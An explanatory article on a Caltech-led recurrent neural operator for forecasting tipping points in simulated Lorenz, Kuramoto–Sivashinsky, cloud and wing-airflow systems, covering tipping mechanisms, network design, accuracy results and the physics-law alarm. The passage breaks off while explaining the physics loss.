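# The Caltech-led deep-learning method for forecasting tipping points

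## What is a tipping point, and what did the Caltech-led team report?

A tipping point is a threshold at which a slowly changing system shifts abruptly, and often irreversibly, to different behaviour. In October 2026 the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) announced a deep-learning method for forecasting tipping points. Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues (2023), in *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces*, tested the method on four simulated systems. It forecast the onset of chaos 64 seconds ahead in one textbook set of equations and 16 seconds ahead in another. It also forecast the loss of low ocean clouds 2.45 years ahead in a simplified climate model, and two abrupt changes in the airflow over a tilting wing.

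Those seconds are units of simulated time and mean little on their own. The number of steps the network had to predict is more informative, with each step starting from its own previous prediction. In the first system, one step covered 0.32 seconds, so 64 seconds took 200 steps. The 16 seconds took 10 steps, and the 2.45 years took 7 steps of about 128 days each.

### Systems, forcing and chaos

A system, in this field, is anything whose condition changes over time by definite rules: the atmosphere, an ocean current, the air around a wing. Its state is the full description of that condition at one moment. The state may be a handful of numbers, such as temperature and cloud cover, or a whole field, such as the velocity of the air at every point around the wing. Forcing is the outside influence that changes over time and drives the system. In the cloud model the forcing is the concentration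 of carbon dioxide, and for the wing it is the angle at which the wing meets the air. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, put these pieces into one equation:

dx/dt = f(x, λ(t))

Here x is the state, λ(t) is the forcing at time t, and the function f gives the rate at which the state changes. If the forcing stays constant, the system usually settles into a lasting pattern, such as a resting state or a repeating cycle. Research on tipping points is largely about what happens to that pattern, and to a system following it, as the forcing changes.

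A stationary system keeps the same rules and statistics over time, so a long enough record of its past is a fair sample of its future. In a non-stationary system, the rules or statistics change. The climate under rising carbon dioxide is non-stationary, so a forecaster who studies only its past is studying conditions that are disappearing.

Chaos is a separate property from non-stationarity. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until two runs share only their general character. Such a system can still be stationary, and a system whose rules change can behave quite regularly.

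The first textbook test combines the two properties. It uses the Lorenz equations, a three-variable simplification of atmospheric motion from 1963. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues start one coefficient, ρ, at 162 and let it rise ever faster. At about 40 seconds it passes 166, and the motion changes from a repeating cycle to chaos. Their second test uses the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes a quantity that varies along a line as well as in time. It also goes from periodic to chaotic as a coefficient drifts. In both tests, the chaos begins only after the tipping point. The network learned from regular motion, which is much easier to extend over 200 steps than chaos. This makes the 64-second figure less surprising, though the network still had to learn the slow drift.

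### A tipping point in one equation

The simplest equation with a tipping point has one state variable, x, and one forcing, r:

dx/dt = r − x²

When r = 1, the right-hand side is zero at x = 1 and x = −1, so the state can rest at either value. The resting state at 1 is stable. If x is pushed up to 1.1, its rate of change becomes 1 − 1.21 = −0.21 and it falls back, and if x is pushed down to 0.9, the rate is +0.19 and it climbs back. The resting state at −1 is unstable, because x climbs away towards 1 if it starts at −0.9 and falls faster and faster, without limit, if it starts at −1.1.

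For any positive r, there is a stable state at √r and an unstable one at −√r. No real system would stay at the unstable state for long, but it matters because systems that start above it settle at √r, while those that start below it decrease without limit.

As r falls slowly, the two states move closer together. They are at 0.5 and −0.5 when r = 0.25, and at 0.1 and −0.1 when r = 0.01. At r = 0 they merge. Once r is negative, the right-hand side is negative for every value of x, so the system has no steady state. A bifurcation is a value of the forcing at which a system's stable states appear, vanish or change character. When a stable and an unstable state merge and disappear, as they do here, it is called a saddle-node bifurcation. The forcing passed smoothly through zero, and x fell gradually from 1 until the stable state it had been tracking disappeared.

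In this equation, a small disturbance near the stable state dies away at a rate of 2√r, which is 2 when r = 1 but only 0.2 when r = 0.01. The system therefore recovers ten times more slowly near the bifurcation, even though it still looks stable. This slowing is the basis of traditional early-warning signals, chiefly a rise in variance and in autocorrelation (the resemblance between successive measurements).

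The other feature is that collapse can be delayed, with the system looking much the same for some time after it crosses its threshold. If r stops just past the bifurcation, at −0.01, the state takes about 31 units of time to pass through the region where the resting states used to be, compared with about 3 units if r = −1.

The equation also gives a first idea of why tipping can be irreversible. Suppose r dips below zero for a time, x slides down to −2, and somebody then restores r to 1. The stable state at 1 is back, but x now lies below the unstable state at −1 and keeps falling. In a real system the fall would end somewhere, and a slightly richer equation supplies the landing place:

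dx/dt = r + x − x³

With r = 0 this has two stable states, at 1 and −1, and an unstable one between them at 0. A system in the upper state stays there as r falls, until r reaches about −0.385, where the upper state vanishes and the system drops to the lower one, near −1.15. Raising r back to −0.3, 0 or 0.3 does not return the system to the upper state, because the lower state is still stable at those values. The lower state vanishes only when r passes +0.385, and the system then jumps back up. This failure to return to the old state when the forcing returns to its old value is called hysteresis. The cloud model also shows hysteresis, because once the clouds have broken up, bringing carbon dioxide back below the threshold does not immediately restore them.

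### Three ways to tip

The loss of a stable state is only one cause of tipping. Ashwin and colleagues distinguish three, as does a later review, *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020). To show that each can act alone, they produce all three in one very simple climate model. The model treats the Earth's surface as a layer of ocean 30 metres deep with a single average temperature. Sunlight warms the layer and outgoing radiation cools it. The only feedback is that a colder planet has more ice, which reflects sunlight and cools the planet further. Under suitable conditions the model has a warm stable temperature and a cooler unstable one, just as r − x² has two resting states when r is positive. With the standard constants, these temperatures are about 292 and 281 kelvin, or 18 and 8 °C.

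The example already described is bifurcation-induced tipping. Ashwin and colleagues dim the model's sunlight by 0.04 per cent of its original strength each year. The stable and unstable temperatures move closer until they merge, and the temperature then collapses.

Noise-induced tipping can happen without any change in the forcing. The stable state stays where it is, but a run of random fluctuations happens to push the system across the unstable state. In climate models this noise often represents weather, which is fast and erratic compared with the ocean and the ice. In the ocean-layer model, a random cooling of about ten degrees is enough to send the planet irreversibly into an ice-covered state. Sutera, who first added noise to this model, found a characteristic time of about 100,000 years for such transitions.

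Rate-induced tipping is the least intuitive of the three. A stable state exists at every value the forcing takes, but it moves, and the system fails to keep up with it. A small change to the first equation shows how this can happen. Let both resting states slide upwards together at a steady speed v:

dx/dt = r − (x − λ)², with λ increasing at speed v

The stable state now sits at λ + √r and the unstable one at λ − √r, always the same distance apart. Measure the system's position relative to the moving pair, by writing y = x − λ, and the equation becomes

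dy/dt = (r − v) − y²

This is the original equation with r − v in place of r. At low speeds, the system trails slightly behind the stable state without tipping. Once v exceeds r, it can no longer keep up, and the unstable state overtakes it from below. Ashwin and colleagues solve a mirror image of this equation and find the same critical speed. The resting state remains stable throughout, and every value of the forcing is safe, but the forcing changes too quickly for the system to follow.

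In the ocean-layer model they produce the same effect by changing the constants that link temperature to reflected sunlight, without letting the two resting temperatures merge. When the rate constant for the change is 0.18 per year, the temperature strays and then returns, but at 0.19 it never does. Another climate example is the "compost bomb", a proposed instability in which carbon-rich soil that warms quickly enough heats itself through decay faster than it can shed the heat.

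Whether tipping can be forecast depends on its cause. Slowing recovery can signal an approaching bifurcation, but noise-induced and rate-induced tipping don't require any loss of stability, so Ashwin and colleagues see no reason why methods that rely on this signal should usefully predict them. They regard noise-induced tipping as intrinsically unpredictable. Similar methods may work for some rate-induced cases, where a change of viewpoint turns the problem back into a bifurcation, as it did above. Real systems can also combine these causes. If forcing changes fast enough, a system may even pass a bifurcation without tipping, although a slower change would have tipped it.

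Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues present their method as suitable for arbitrary types of tipping point. However, they class both of their textbook tests as bifurcation-induced, although a repeating cycle vanishes in these tests instead of a resting state. The tests therefore support the method on the kind of tipping that gives a forecaster the most information. They cannot show that it would predict a chance fluctuation, and it is hard to see how any method could give the date of one.

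### Why forecasts are difficult

Even when the cause is a plain bifurcation, tipping points in real systems are hard to forecast. The threshold in r − x² is obvious because the equation is known and has one variable, but the atmosphere has a vast number of variables, many feedbacks among them, and no formula that gives the critical value. Chaos also limits how far ahead anyone can predict the exact state, because every measurement contains some error and the error grows. This doesn't necessarily rule out forecasting the tipping point, which is a change in the system's general behaviour, but a model that gets the state wrong can easily get the drift wrong too.

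The direct way to forecast a tipping point is to simulate the system until it tips. Researchers model climate and airflow with partial differential equations, which relate changes in time to changes across space, and solve them on a grid of points. Capturing small eddies and thin cloud layers requires a fine grid, and reaching a distant tipping point requires a long run, so the simulation soon takes too much computing power to be practical. As Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues note, researchers therefore often use a coarse grid or simulate only a small part of the domain, which may reduce accuracy or generality. The cloud model in their tests, a set of five coupled equations, came about partly for this reason. Singer and the climate scientist Tapio Schneider developed it in part to help explain what earlier high-resolution simulations of cloud break-up had shown.

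A trained neural network runs far faster than a conventional solver, which makes machine learning an attractive way to reduce computing time. But a network learns from examples, and there are no suitable ones for climate tipping points. The modern record that Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues have in mind, a reconstruction of global weather from some forty years of observations, contains no tipping event. Palaeoclimate data point to abrupt shifts in the distant past, but they lack the detailed global fields that this kind of network trains on, and the climate that produced them had different forcing.

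A network trained only on normal behaviour tends to predict more normal behaviour, or nonsense when conditions move outside its training data. The team uses the nonsense as a warning. They train the network only on data from before the tipping point, run it forward, and raise an alarm when its predictions begin to break a known physical law, such as the conservation of mass or the rule that air flowing at low speed neither piles up nor thins out. The main attraction for climate work is that the network doesn't need examples of tipping points. The drawback is that the alarm depends on the network failing at the right moment and for the right reason.

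### From preprint to PNAS

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on August 17, 2023, as a preprint, a paper that researchers make public themselves. They posted revisions on January 6 and January 14, 2026. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the paper later that year, and Caltech's release, *Forecasting Tipping Points with AI* (2026), followed on October 15.

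The release credits the team with "key steps" towards deep-learning models that can predict irreversible shifts in climate and other systems. The word "steps" makes this a reasonable description, since all the tests ran on simulated data and the only climate test used the five-equation cloud model. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues are less careful in the paper, where they once call the cloud model a "real-world system", though elsewhere they more accurately call it an idealization.

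The 2026 revision lists seven authors: Miguel Liu-Schiaffini, Sze Chai Leung, Hyunji Jane Bae and Anima Anandkumar of Caltech, Clare Singer of the University of Colorado Boulder, and Nikola Kovachki and Kamyar Azizzadenesheli of the chip company NVIDIA. Liu-Schiaffini, who received a bachelor's degree from Caltech in 2025, is now a graduate student at Stanford University, and Azizzadenesheli is now at Project Prometheus, according to Caltech's *Extending AI Architectures to Address Continuous Scientific Problems*, a news item about a related paper.

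In the first version, which had six authors, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues tested the method on the Lorenz equations, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and the cloud model. The revision added the wing experiments and two authors, Leung and Bae, who work on simulated airflow. Schneider was an author on the first version, but in the revision the team instead thanks Schneider in the acknowledgements for a helpful discussion.

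Much of the rest carried over unchanged. The 2023 version already had the network, the physical-law alarm and the statistical argument for limiting false alarms. The main cloud forecast and the network's reported errors on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation are identical in the two versions. The biggest addition in the revision, three years later, is the wing problem, which is much larger than the others because its state is a field of air velocities over a two-dimensional region. The revision also includes trials in which the forcing changes at different speeds, and others in which no tipping point occurs and the method should give no warning.

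In both versions, the team acknowledges a Mellon Mays Undergraduate Fellowship for Liu-Schiaffini, support for Singer from Eric and Wendy Schmidt and from Charles Trimble, and Anandkumar's endowed Bren chair. The revision adds the sponsors of the airfoil research, including the US Office of Naval Research (through the SciAI Center), Caltech's Center for Autonomous Systems and Technologies and its Carver Mead New Adventures Fund, as well as a grant from the W. M. Keck Foundation. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center provided the computer time for the wing simulations. The team's code has been public since the first preprint, in a GitHub repository linked from both versions.

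## How does the network learn a system that keeps changing?

To forecast a non-stationary system, a network has to learn how the state moves and how that movement changes over time. In the two textbook tests, it must infer that change from the state's history, because its input doesn't include the forcing. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues cut the record into consecutive stretches of equal length and train the network to predict each stretch from the one before, using a memory that it updates as it goes. The length of a stretch is the forecasting interval, ΔT, which is 0.32 seconds for the Lorenz equations and 1.6 seconds for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation.

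The Caltech-led team calls its network a recurrent neural operator (RNO). "Recurrent" refers to the network's memory, and a neural operator is a neural network that maps whole functions, such as a velocity field, to other functions. Ye, Zhang and Wang use the same name for a different method in *Recurrent Neural Operators* (2025).

### From lists of numbers to functions

An ordinary network layer takes a list of numbers v, multiplies it by a table of learned weights W, adds learned constants b, and applies a simple nonlinear function s to each result:

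v_new = s(Wv + b)

Without s, a stack of layers would amount to a single multiplication and could represent only straight-line relationships. Suppose v holds the velocity of a fluid at 64 points along a line, and the output also has 64 values. Then W contains 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. Measuring the same fluid at 128 points would require 128 × 128 = 16,384 weights, so the trained W could not be used.

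A neural operator replaces the table with a function κ(x, y), called a kernel, which gives the influence of the input at point y on the output at point x. The sum over the list becomes an integral:

(Kv)(x) = ∫ κ(x, y) v(y) dy

A computer still evaluates this as a sum over grid points, with each term multiplied by the spacing between points. Doubling the number of points halves the spacing, so the total hardly changes if the functions are smooth. The kernel has the same number of learned parameters however many points the grid has.

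Working through every pair of points is slow on a fine grid. The Fourier neural operator, on which the RNO builds, assumes that the influence of y on x depends only on the distance and direction between them. The integral is then a convolution, and convolution becomes simple multiplication once both functions have been split into waves. The layer works in four steps:

1. Split the input function into waves of different frequencies with a Fourier transform.
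2. Keep a fixed number k of the lowest frequencies, or modes, and drop the rest.
3. Multiply the waves that remain by learned weights, R.
4. Transform the result back into a function.

In symbols, with F for the Fourier transform:

Kv = F⁻¹(R · Fv) + W′v

The last term is a small ordinary network that acts on each point separately. If the input is 3 sin x + 0.5 sin 9x and the layer keeps frequencies up to 5, the integral passes the first wave and removes the second, but the second can still reach the output through W′v. The nonlinear function that follows also creates new frequencies, just as squaring sin x produces a wave of twice the frequency. A network can therefore produce finer detail than its k modes alone could represent.

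Before the first Fourier layer, the network expands the value at each point into a longer list of d numbers, and after the last layer it reduces the list again. Each frequency then needs d × d weights. For the Lorenz system, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues use k = 24 frequencies and d = 48, so the integral in one Fourier layer has 24 × 48 × 48 = 55,296 weights, regardless of the number of samples in the record.

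### Does it stay accurate on a new grid?

A fixed set of weights allows a trained network to run on any grid, but doesn't guarantee accurate results. But Caltech reports that in a related project, neural operators trained on 128 × 128 grids remained accurate at 64 × 64 and 256 × 256, while conventional networks generally became less accurate.

Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025), in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, found the opposite. They tested Fourier neural operators on flow through porous material, the Burgers equation (a simple model of shock waves) and the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. In one experiment, they filtered all the porous-flow data to remove frequencies above a certain limit, trained a network on a grid 16 points wide, and ran it on finer grids. The finer grids held no new information, yet the network made large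 errors at frequencies absent from both the training and test data. On Navier–Stokes, the error varied about tenfold between resolutions, and spurious fine detail built up from one time step to the next, which is a concern for any method that runs a network forward on its own predictions.

In *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025), Duruisseaux, Kossaifi and Anandkumar, the senior author of the tipping-point paper, instead attribute many such failures to poor tuning and poor data handling. One common mistake is to keep too many modes. The nonlinear functions then generate waves too short for the grid to represent, which show up as false long waves, an effect called aliasing. But Sakarvadia and colleagues searched systematically for good settings on each dataset, so carelessness alone does not explain the failures, although the best settings for one grid may not transfer best to another.

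There is also a mathematical limit. Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, construct a family of very simple operators whose outputs agree at every point of the training grid but can differ arbitrarily in between. A single example is enough to learn such an operator perfectly on the training grid. On a grid m times finer, however, the family contains an operator for which the expected squared error of every method is at least

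(a²/4)(1 − 1/m)

where a is the smallest size the input can have. More data doesn't help, because none of it comes from the points in between. The proof depends on outputs that can jump about between grid points. If the true and predicted outputs are both smooth enough, the error on the finer grid is at most the error on the coarse one plus a term that depends on how far apart the grids are. Solutions of many physical equations are this smooth, so the theorem doesn't rule out transfer for fluids or climate.

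Subedi and Tewari also point out that researchers sometimes confuse this kind of transfer with discretization invariance, the property that Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues claim for the RNO. Formally, discretization invariance means that the network's output converges as the *input* grid becomes finer. It doesn't make the output correct at points where the network had no training data.

How well a network works on a grid it wasn't trained on seems to depend on the problem and on how much the resolution changes. *PTNO* (2026), on simulations of particle transport, reports steady accuracy between half and full training resolution, and a moderate loss at double. In one test at double resolution, running the network directly on the finer grid was still better than enlarging its coarse prediction. On a grid ten times finer, predictions were typically off by a factor of more than 200,000. Adding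 100 high-resolution examples to the training data reduced this to a factor of about 230, still too large to be useful. *Neural Operator Processes for Probabilistic Operator Learning under Partial Observations* (2026) describes one model that is nearly unaffected by a change of grid on one benchmark but clearly worse on porous flow. Some of the error can come from supporting components such as the layers that rescale values inside a network, which, according to *QuadNorm* (2026), compute different averages on different grids.

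Mixing resolutions in the training data is the most practical remedy. Sakarvadia and colleagues obtained much better results by using a few fine examples and many coarse ones, which take less compute to produce. *Multiresolution Sobolev Trained Fourier Neural Operator for Cross-Resolution Surrogate Modelling* (2026) reports a similar gain for two fluids moving through porous rock, without increasing the total number of examples.

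This doesn't undermine the Lorenz and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky results, because Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues sampled their training and test data at the same intervals. But it would matter to anyone who trained the RNO on coarse climate data and then used it to forecast on a much finer grid.

### Adding a memory

The layers described so far treat each stretch of the record in isolation. The Markov neural operator (MNO) does too. It is an earlier design by several of the same researchers and one of the two comparisons in the tests. Its original form predicts the next state from the current state alone. This works for a stationary system whose state is fully known, but when the forcing drifts, the same state can evolve differently at different times. To make the comparison fairer, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues gave the MNO a whole stretch as input instead of a single moment.

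The other comparison is with a standard recurrent neural network (RNN), which has a memory but works on fixed-length lists of numbers. In the Lorenz, Kuramoto–Sivashinsky and cloud tests, this RNN is a gated recurrent unit. A gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the memory enters a calculation. The RNO has the same arrangement of gates but uses functions instead of lists and Fourier layers instead of tables of weights.

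At each step, a cell of the RNO receives the latest stretch of the record, u, and a hidden function, h, which is its memory. In the equations below, each K is a separate Fourier layer, each b is a learned function, and a dot means multiplication point by point. The first calculation gives the reset gate:

r = sigmoid(K_r u + K′_r h + b_r)

The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so r has a value in that range at every point of the stretch. The update gate has the same form but its own weights:

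z = sigmoid(K_z u + K′_z h + b_z)

Next the cell computes a candidate for the new memory from the latest stretch and the old memory. The reset gate multiplies the old memory first, so where r is near 0 the candidate depends almost entirely on the new data:

ĥ = φ(K_h u + K′_h (r · h) + b_h)

Here φ is another simple nonlinear function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged apart from a constant factor and levels off for negative ones. Finally, the update gate blends the old memory with the candidate:

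h_new = (1 − z) · h + z · ĥ

When z is 0.1, the cell keeps 90 per cent of its old memory at each step, so about 35 per cent remains after ten steps. A z close to 1 replaces almost all of the old memory with the candidate in one step. Training sets the gates' weights, so the network can learn to retain slow changes, such as a drift in the forcing, while following fast ones.

For the two textbook systems, the team stacks three of these cells. Each passes its new hidden function up to the next cell and also keeps it for the next step in time. A final small network turns the top cell's output into the predicted stretch.

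### Warming up and running free

At the start of a run the memory holds only a learned default, so the first predictions tend to be poor. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up phase, in which they feed the RNO several stretches of true data to update its memory and discard its predictions. Five stretches were enough for the RNO on both textbook systems (1.6 seconds of Lorenz data and 8 seconds of Kuramoto–Sivashinsky data), while the RNN needed ten.

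In the prediction phase, the network no longer receives true data. It predicts one stretch, uses that prediction as its next input, and repeats this for as many steps as the forecast requires. Any error in one step becomes part of the input to the next, so a network that predicts single steps very accurately can still be far off after a hundred steps.

The team prepares for this by making the network run on its own output during training. The training loss, the number that training tries to reduce, adds up the errors over the first M steps:

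loss = λ₁‖u₁ − û₁‖ + λ₂‖u₂ − û₂‖ + … + λ_M‖u_M − û_M‖

Here u_n is the true stretch n steps ahead, û_n is the predicted one, and the double bars denote the overall size of the difference. The weights λ are all 1, so an error at the last step counts as much as an error at the first. M is 12 for the Lorenz system and 5 for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation.

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues trained the RNN on the Lorenz system with three values of M. With M = 1, its error was 1.1 per cent after one step, 16 per cent after two and 35 per cent after eight. With M = 8, the error was 1.4 per cent after one step and 1.5 per cent after eight. Raising M to 12 made the short forecasts worse, with errors of 5 to 6 per cent, because training settled on a poorer solution. Longer training sequences make optimization harder, and they help less in a strongly chaotic system because the distant steps are unpredictable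 anyway.

### The two test systems

Patel and Ott (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points*, set up both systems and chose the schedules on which their forcing drifts. The first is the Lorenz-63 system, with three variables X, Y and Z:

dX/dt = 10(Y − X)

dY/dt = X(ρ(t) − Z) − Y

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

ρ(t) = 154 + 8·exp(t/100)

ρ reaches its tipping value of 166 when 8·exp(t/100) equals 12, at t = 40.5 seconds. Each simulated run starts at t = −600, when ρ is 154.02, and ends at t = 200. Over the first 400 seconds, ρ rises by only about 1. It later takes less than 70 seconds to go from 160 to 166, so most of the record before the tipping point contains very little drift.

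The team generated 15 runs, ten for training and five for calibration and testing. All follow the same schedule for ρ and differ only in their starting states. The Lorenz results therefore show only whether the network can learn that particular drift, not whether it can handle drift at an unfamiliar speed.

The reported sampling interval for the Lorenz data, 0.05 seconds, seems inconsistent with the network's 24 modes. It gives only six samples in a 0.32-second stretch, enough to distinguish four frequencies, counting zero, so most of the modes' weights would go unused. The code may pad each stretch with extra points, or the true interval may be 0.005 seconds, which would give 64 samples.

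The second system, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (KS) equation, describes a quantity u that varies in time and around a loop of length 2π:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x + ∂²u/∂x² + κ(t) ∂⁴u/∂x⁴ = 0

κ(t) = 0.0753 + 0.0034·exp(t/75.3)

The second-derivative term makes waves grow, and the fourth-derivative term damps them, especially the short ones. A small wave that fits q times around the loop grows at a rate of q² − κq⁴. With κ = 0.08, the rate is positive for q = 1, 2 and 3 and strongly negative from q = 4 upwards. The remaining term, u ∂u/∂x, passes energy from the growing waves to the damped ones, which stops the pattern from growing without limit.

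The tipping point is near κ = 0.08, where regular travelling waves give way to chaos. More damping leads to chaos here because the regular motion exists only within a limited range of κ, and κ rises past the top of that range. The time of the tipping point is less clear than in the Lorenz system. By the formula, κ reaches 0.0800 at about t = 24 seconds, but Patel and Ott found that their simulated runs turned chaotic near t = 40, when κ is about 0.081. Either the exact threshold is slightly above 0.08, or the waves stay regular for a while after crossing it. The difference is as long as the 16-second forecast that Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues make for this system, so the accuracy of that forecast depends on which time is taken as correct.

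Patel and Ott also showed that the training data needs to contain enough drift. They used a reservoir computer, a recurrent network in which training adjusts only the output layer. It anticipated the Lorenz tipping point when ρ had risen from 154 to 162 in the training data. When ρ had risen only from 165.5 to 165.6, the network predicted regular motion indefinitely, even though these values were much closer to the threshold. Adding a little random noise to the simulated system solved the problem, apparently because the noise pushed the state off its regular path and so gave the network examples of how the system behaves nearby.

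### How accurate are the predictions?

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues measure accuracy by the relative L² error, which is the size of the prediction error divided by the size of the true signal. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of zero everywhere scores 1.

| System | Steps ahead | Simulated time | RNO | MNO | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 1 | 1.6 s | 0.0030 | 0.0050 | 0.0525 |
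| KS | 4 | 6.4 s | 0.0031 | 0.0150 | 0.1443 |
| KS | 8 | 12.8 s | 0.0419 | 0.2901 | 0.5488 |
| KS | 12 | 19.2 s | 0.1410 | 1.0751 | 0.9031 |
| KS | 20 | 32 s | 0.4008 | 1.3772 | 1.1561 |
| Lorenz | 1 | 0.32 s | 0.0053 | 0.0156 | 0.0141 |
| Lorenz | 8 | 2.6 s | 0.0028 | 0.0579 | 0.0150 |
| Lorenz | 16 | 5.1 s | 0.0068 | 0.1035 | 0.0332 |
| Lorenz | 32 | 10.2 s | 0.0434 | 0.1638 | 0.1096 |
| Lorenz | 64 | 20.5 s | 0.1549 | 0.2274 | 0.2366 |
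| Lorenz | 128 | 41 s | 0.2585 | 0.3114 | 0.3434 |

The RNO has the lowest error in every row. On the KS equation at 20 steps, its error is 70.9 per cent lower than the MNO's, but its forecast is still rough, and the MNO's is almost unrelated to the true waves. The MNO's error there is 1.38, and two wave patterns of equal size and unrelated timing differ by about √2, or 1.41, times their own size. The rows for 8 and 12 steps are more relevant because the tipping-point forecast for this system looks ten steps ahead. In those rows, the RNO's error is between 4 and 14 per cent, while the MNO's ranges from 29 to more than 100 per cent.

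On the Lorenz system, the team's results show that the RNO is at least ten times as accurate as the MNO only at 4, 8 and 16 steps. It is three times as accurate at one step and nearly four times as accurate at 32. The team nonetheless describes the advantage as at least tenfold at every horizon up to 32 steps.

The long Lorenz forecasts are also less accurate than their error scores suggest. Z always stays well above zero, so a forecast that keeps Z at roughly the right level gets much of the signal right even if its timing is completely wrong. The error of the RNN trained with M = 1 stays at about 0.40 from 16 steps onwards, which is probably the error of a forecast that no longer follows the true motion at all. The RNO's error of 0.26 at 128 steps is already more than half of that, and the 64-second tipping forecast needs 200 steps. The tipping forecast can still succeed because the alarm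 checks whether the predicted motion obeys the equations, and motion with the wrong timing can do that.

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues attribute the RNO's advantage to its memory. This is plausible, but the MNO also had the information it needed. The second Lorenz equation can be rearranged to give ρ = Z + (Y + dY/dt)/X, so the forcing can be calculated from a short stretch of noise-free data whenever X isn't zero. The forcing formula also implies that ρ rises at a rate of (ρ − 154)/100 per second, so its current value determines its future values. A network without memory could in principle work out both from one stretch. Memory seems to have made the drift easier to learn, and it should be more valuable with noisy or incomplete measurements, where a single stretch doesn't contain enough information.

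The RNO was also the larger network, which may explain some of its lead. For Lorenz, both operators used 24 modes and a width of 48, but each RNO cell has six Fourier layers, compared with one in each MNO layer, so the RNO had about 4.5 times as many Fourier weights. There is some evidence against this explanation from the cloud model, where the team tuned each design separately and the best MNO used fewer modes and a smaller width than the best RNO.

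### Data, memory and running time

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues suggest using roughly 1,000 training pairs for simple dynamics and 10,000 for complex ones, where each pair is an input stretch and the stretch that follows. They warn that this estimate may not apply to other systems. The ten Lorenz training runs contain roughly 20,000 pairs before the tipping point. The KS data consist of 200 runs of 100 seconds each, with 160 for training, 30 for calibration and 10 for testing. Since each run tips within the first 40 seconds, the training runs provide at most about 4,000 pairs. The data must also be detailed enough to show the processes that matter, because training cannot recover physics that the data leave out.

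The team measured speed on a single NVIDIA P100, a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. The times below are for one complete run.

| System | RNO memory | MNO memory | RNO time | MNO time | Numerical solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 8.1 MB | 1.9 MB | 30.8 s | 11.1 s | about 90 s |
| KS | about 90 MB | about 7 MB | 1.3 s | 0.3 s | about 19 s |
| Clouds | 254 MB | 10 MB | 1.07 s | 0.22 s | about 100 s |

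Fourier weights take up nearly all the memory in the Lorenz case. The network has three cells with six Fourier layers each, and each layer has 55,296 weights of 8 bytes, for a total of 8.0 megabytes. This is small by current standards, but memory use grows quickly with more dimensions because a grid in space and time needs weights for every combination of frequencies. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues suggest sharing weights between layers or storing them at lower precision if memory runs short.

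The running times depend mainly on the number of steps, since the steps must be computed one after another. The Lorenz system is the smallest but the slowest to predict because a run takes 2,500 steps, compared with about 60 for KS.

The RNO is about 3 times as fast as the solver on Lorenz, 15 times on KS and more than 90 times on the cloud model. These ratios are a poor guide to how much time the RNO would save on a large problem. The Lorenz solver takes 800,000 steps through three short equations. An efficient compiled program can do that in well under a second, so the solver's 90-second run time is probably due to slow software. The times also leave out training and generating the training data.

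## How can it forecast an event it has never seen?

The network has no examples of a tipping point to learn from, so Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues look for when its forecast breaks a physical law that the real system always obeys.

### The procedure

The physics loss is a number that measures how badly a predicted future breaks the law. It is zero if the prediction obeys the law exactly. The law can be the system's full set of equations or only part of them, such as the conservation of mass. The procedure has five steps:

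1. Train the network on pre-tipping data.
2. Choose a forecast horizon, T, and use held-back pre-tipping data to find out how large the physics loss normally gets at that horizon. Set the alarm threshold near the top of this range.
3. At the current time, t, warm up the network on the latest true data and run it forward to t + T.
4. Compute the physics loss of the predicted future.
5. If the loss is below the threshold, wait for new data and repeat steps 3 and 4. The first time the loss crosses the threshold, forecast a tipping point at t + T.

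The Lorenz system tips at t = 40.5 seconds, so with a horizon of 64 seconds, a perfectly timed alarm comes at t = −23.5. If the alarm comes one second late, the predicted tipping time is also one second late, and 63 seconds of warning remain. An earlier warning requires a longer horizon, which makes the predictions less accurate.

The network makes mistakes even in the old regime, so without the threshold, ordinary errors would set off the alarm, especially at long horizons. The approach does not depend on the RNO's particular design, and the team runs the same alarm with the MNO and the RNN for comparison.

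### Why check the forecast against a law?

Patel and Ott had already observed that a network's prediction error jumps when a system tips. But nobody can measure that error until the predicted time arrives, which is too late for a warning. A forecaster can instead check the prediction in advance against a physical law that the system will obey whether or not it tips. If the law is correct, a forecast that breaks it must be wrong.

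The physics loss measures only whether a forecast obeys the physical law, so a forecast with a low loss may still be wrong. On the Lorenz system this is partly an advantage, because the RNO's long forecasts have poor timing, which a comparison with the true future would penalize.

A high loss shows that the forecast is wrong, but not why. To conclude that a tipping point is coming, one must also assume that the network stays accurate throughout the old regime and fails soon after the system leaves it. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues argue that even a perfect model of the pre-tipping regime would become less accurate beyond the tipping point. They support this with experiments, but it is not mathematically certain.

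The real system obeys the same laws before and after the tipping point. In the Lorenz test, the same three equations govern the regular motion and the chaos, and only the value of ρ changes. Anandkumar's remark in Caltech's release that the laws of physics stop holding at the tipping point is therefore true only of the network's predictions.

### The Lorenz alarm in numbers

The Lorenz equations give the slope that a path must have at every point. Suppose the forecast passes through X = 10, Y = 20 and Z = 150 at the moment when ρ reaches 166. The equations then require these slopes:

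dX/dt = 10 × (20 − 10) = 100

dY/dt = 10 × (166 − 150) − 20 = 140

dZ/dt = 10 × 20 − (8/3) × 150 = −200

Now suppose the predicted path has the right slopes in X and Z, but Y rises at only 100 per second. The mismatch at that point is 40. The physics loss combines the mismatches along the predicted path:

loss = ‖dû/dt − f(û, ρ(t))‖

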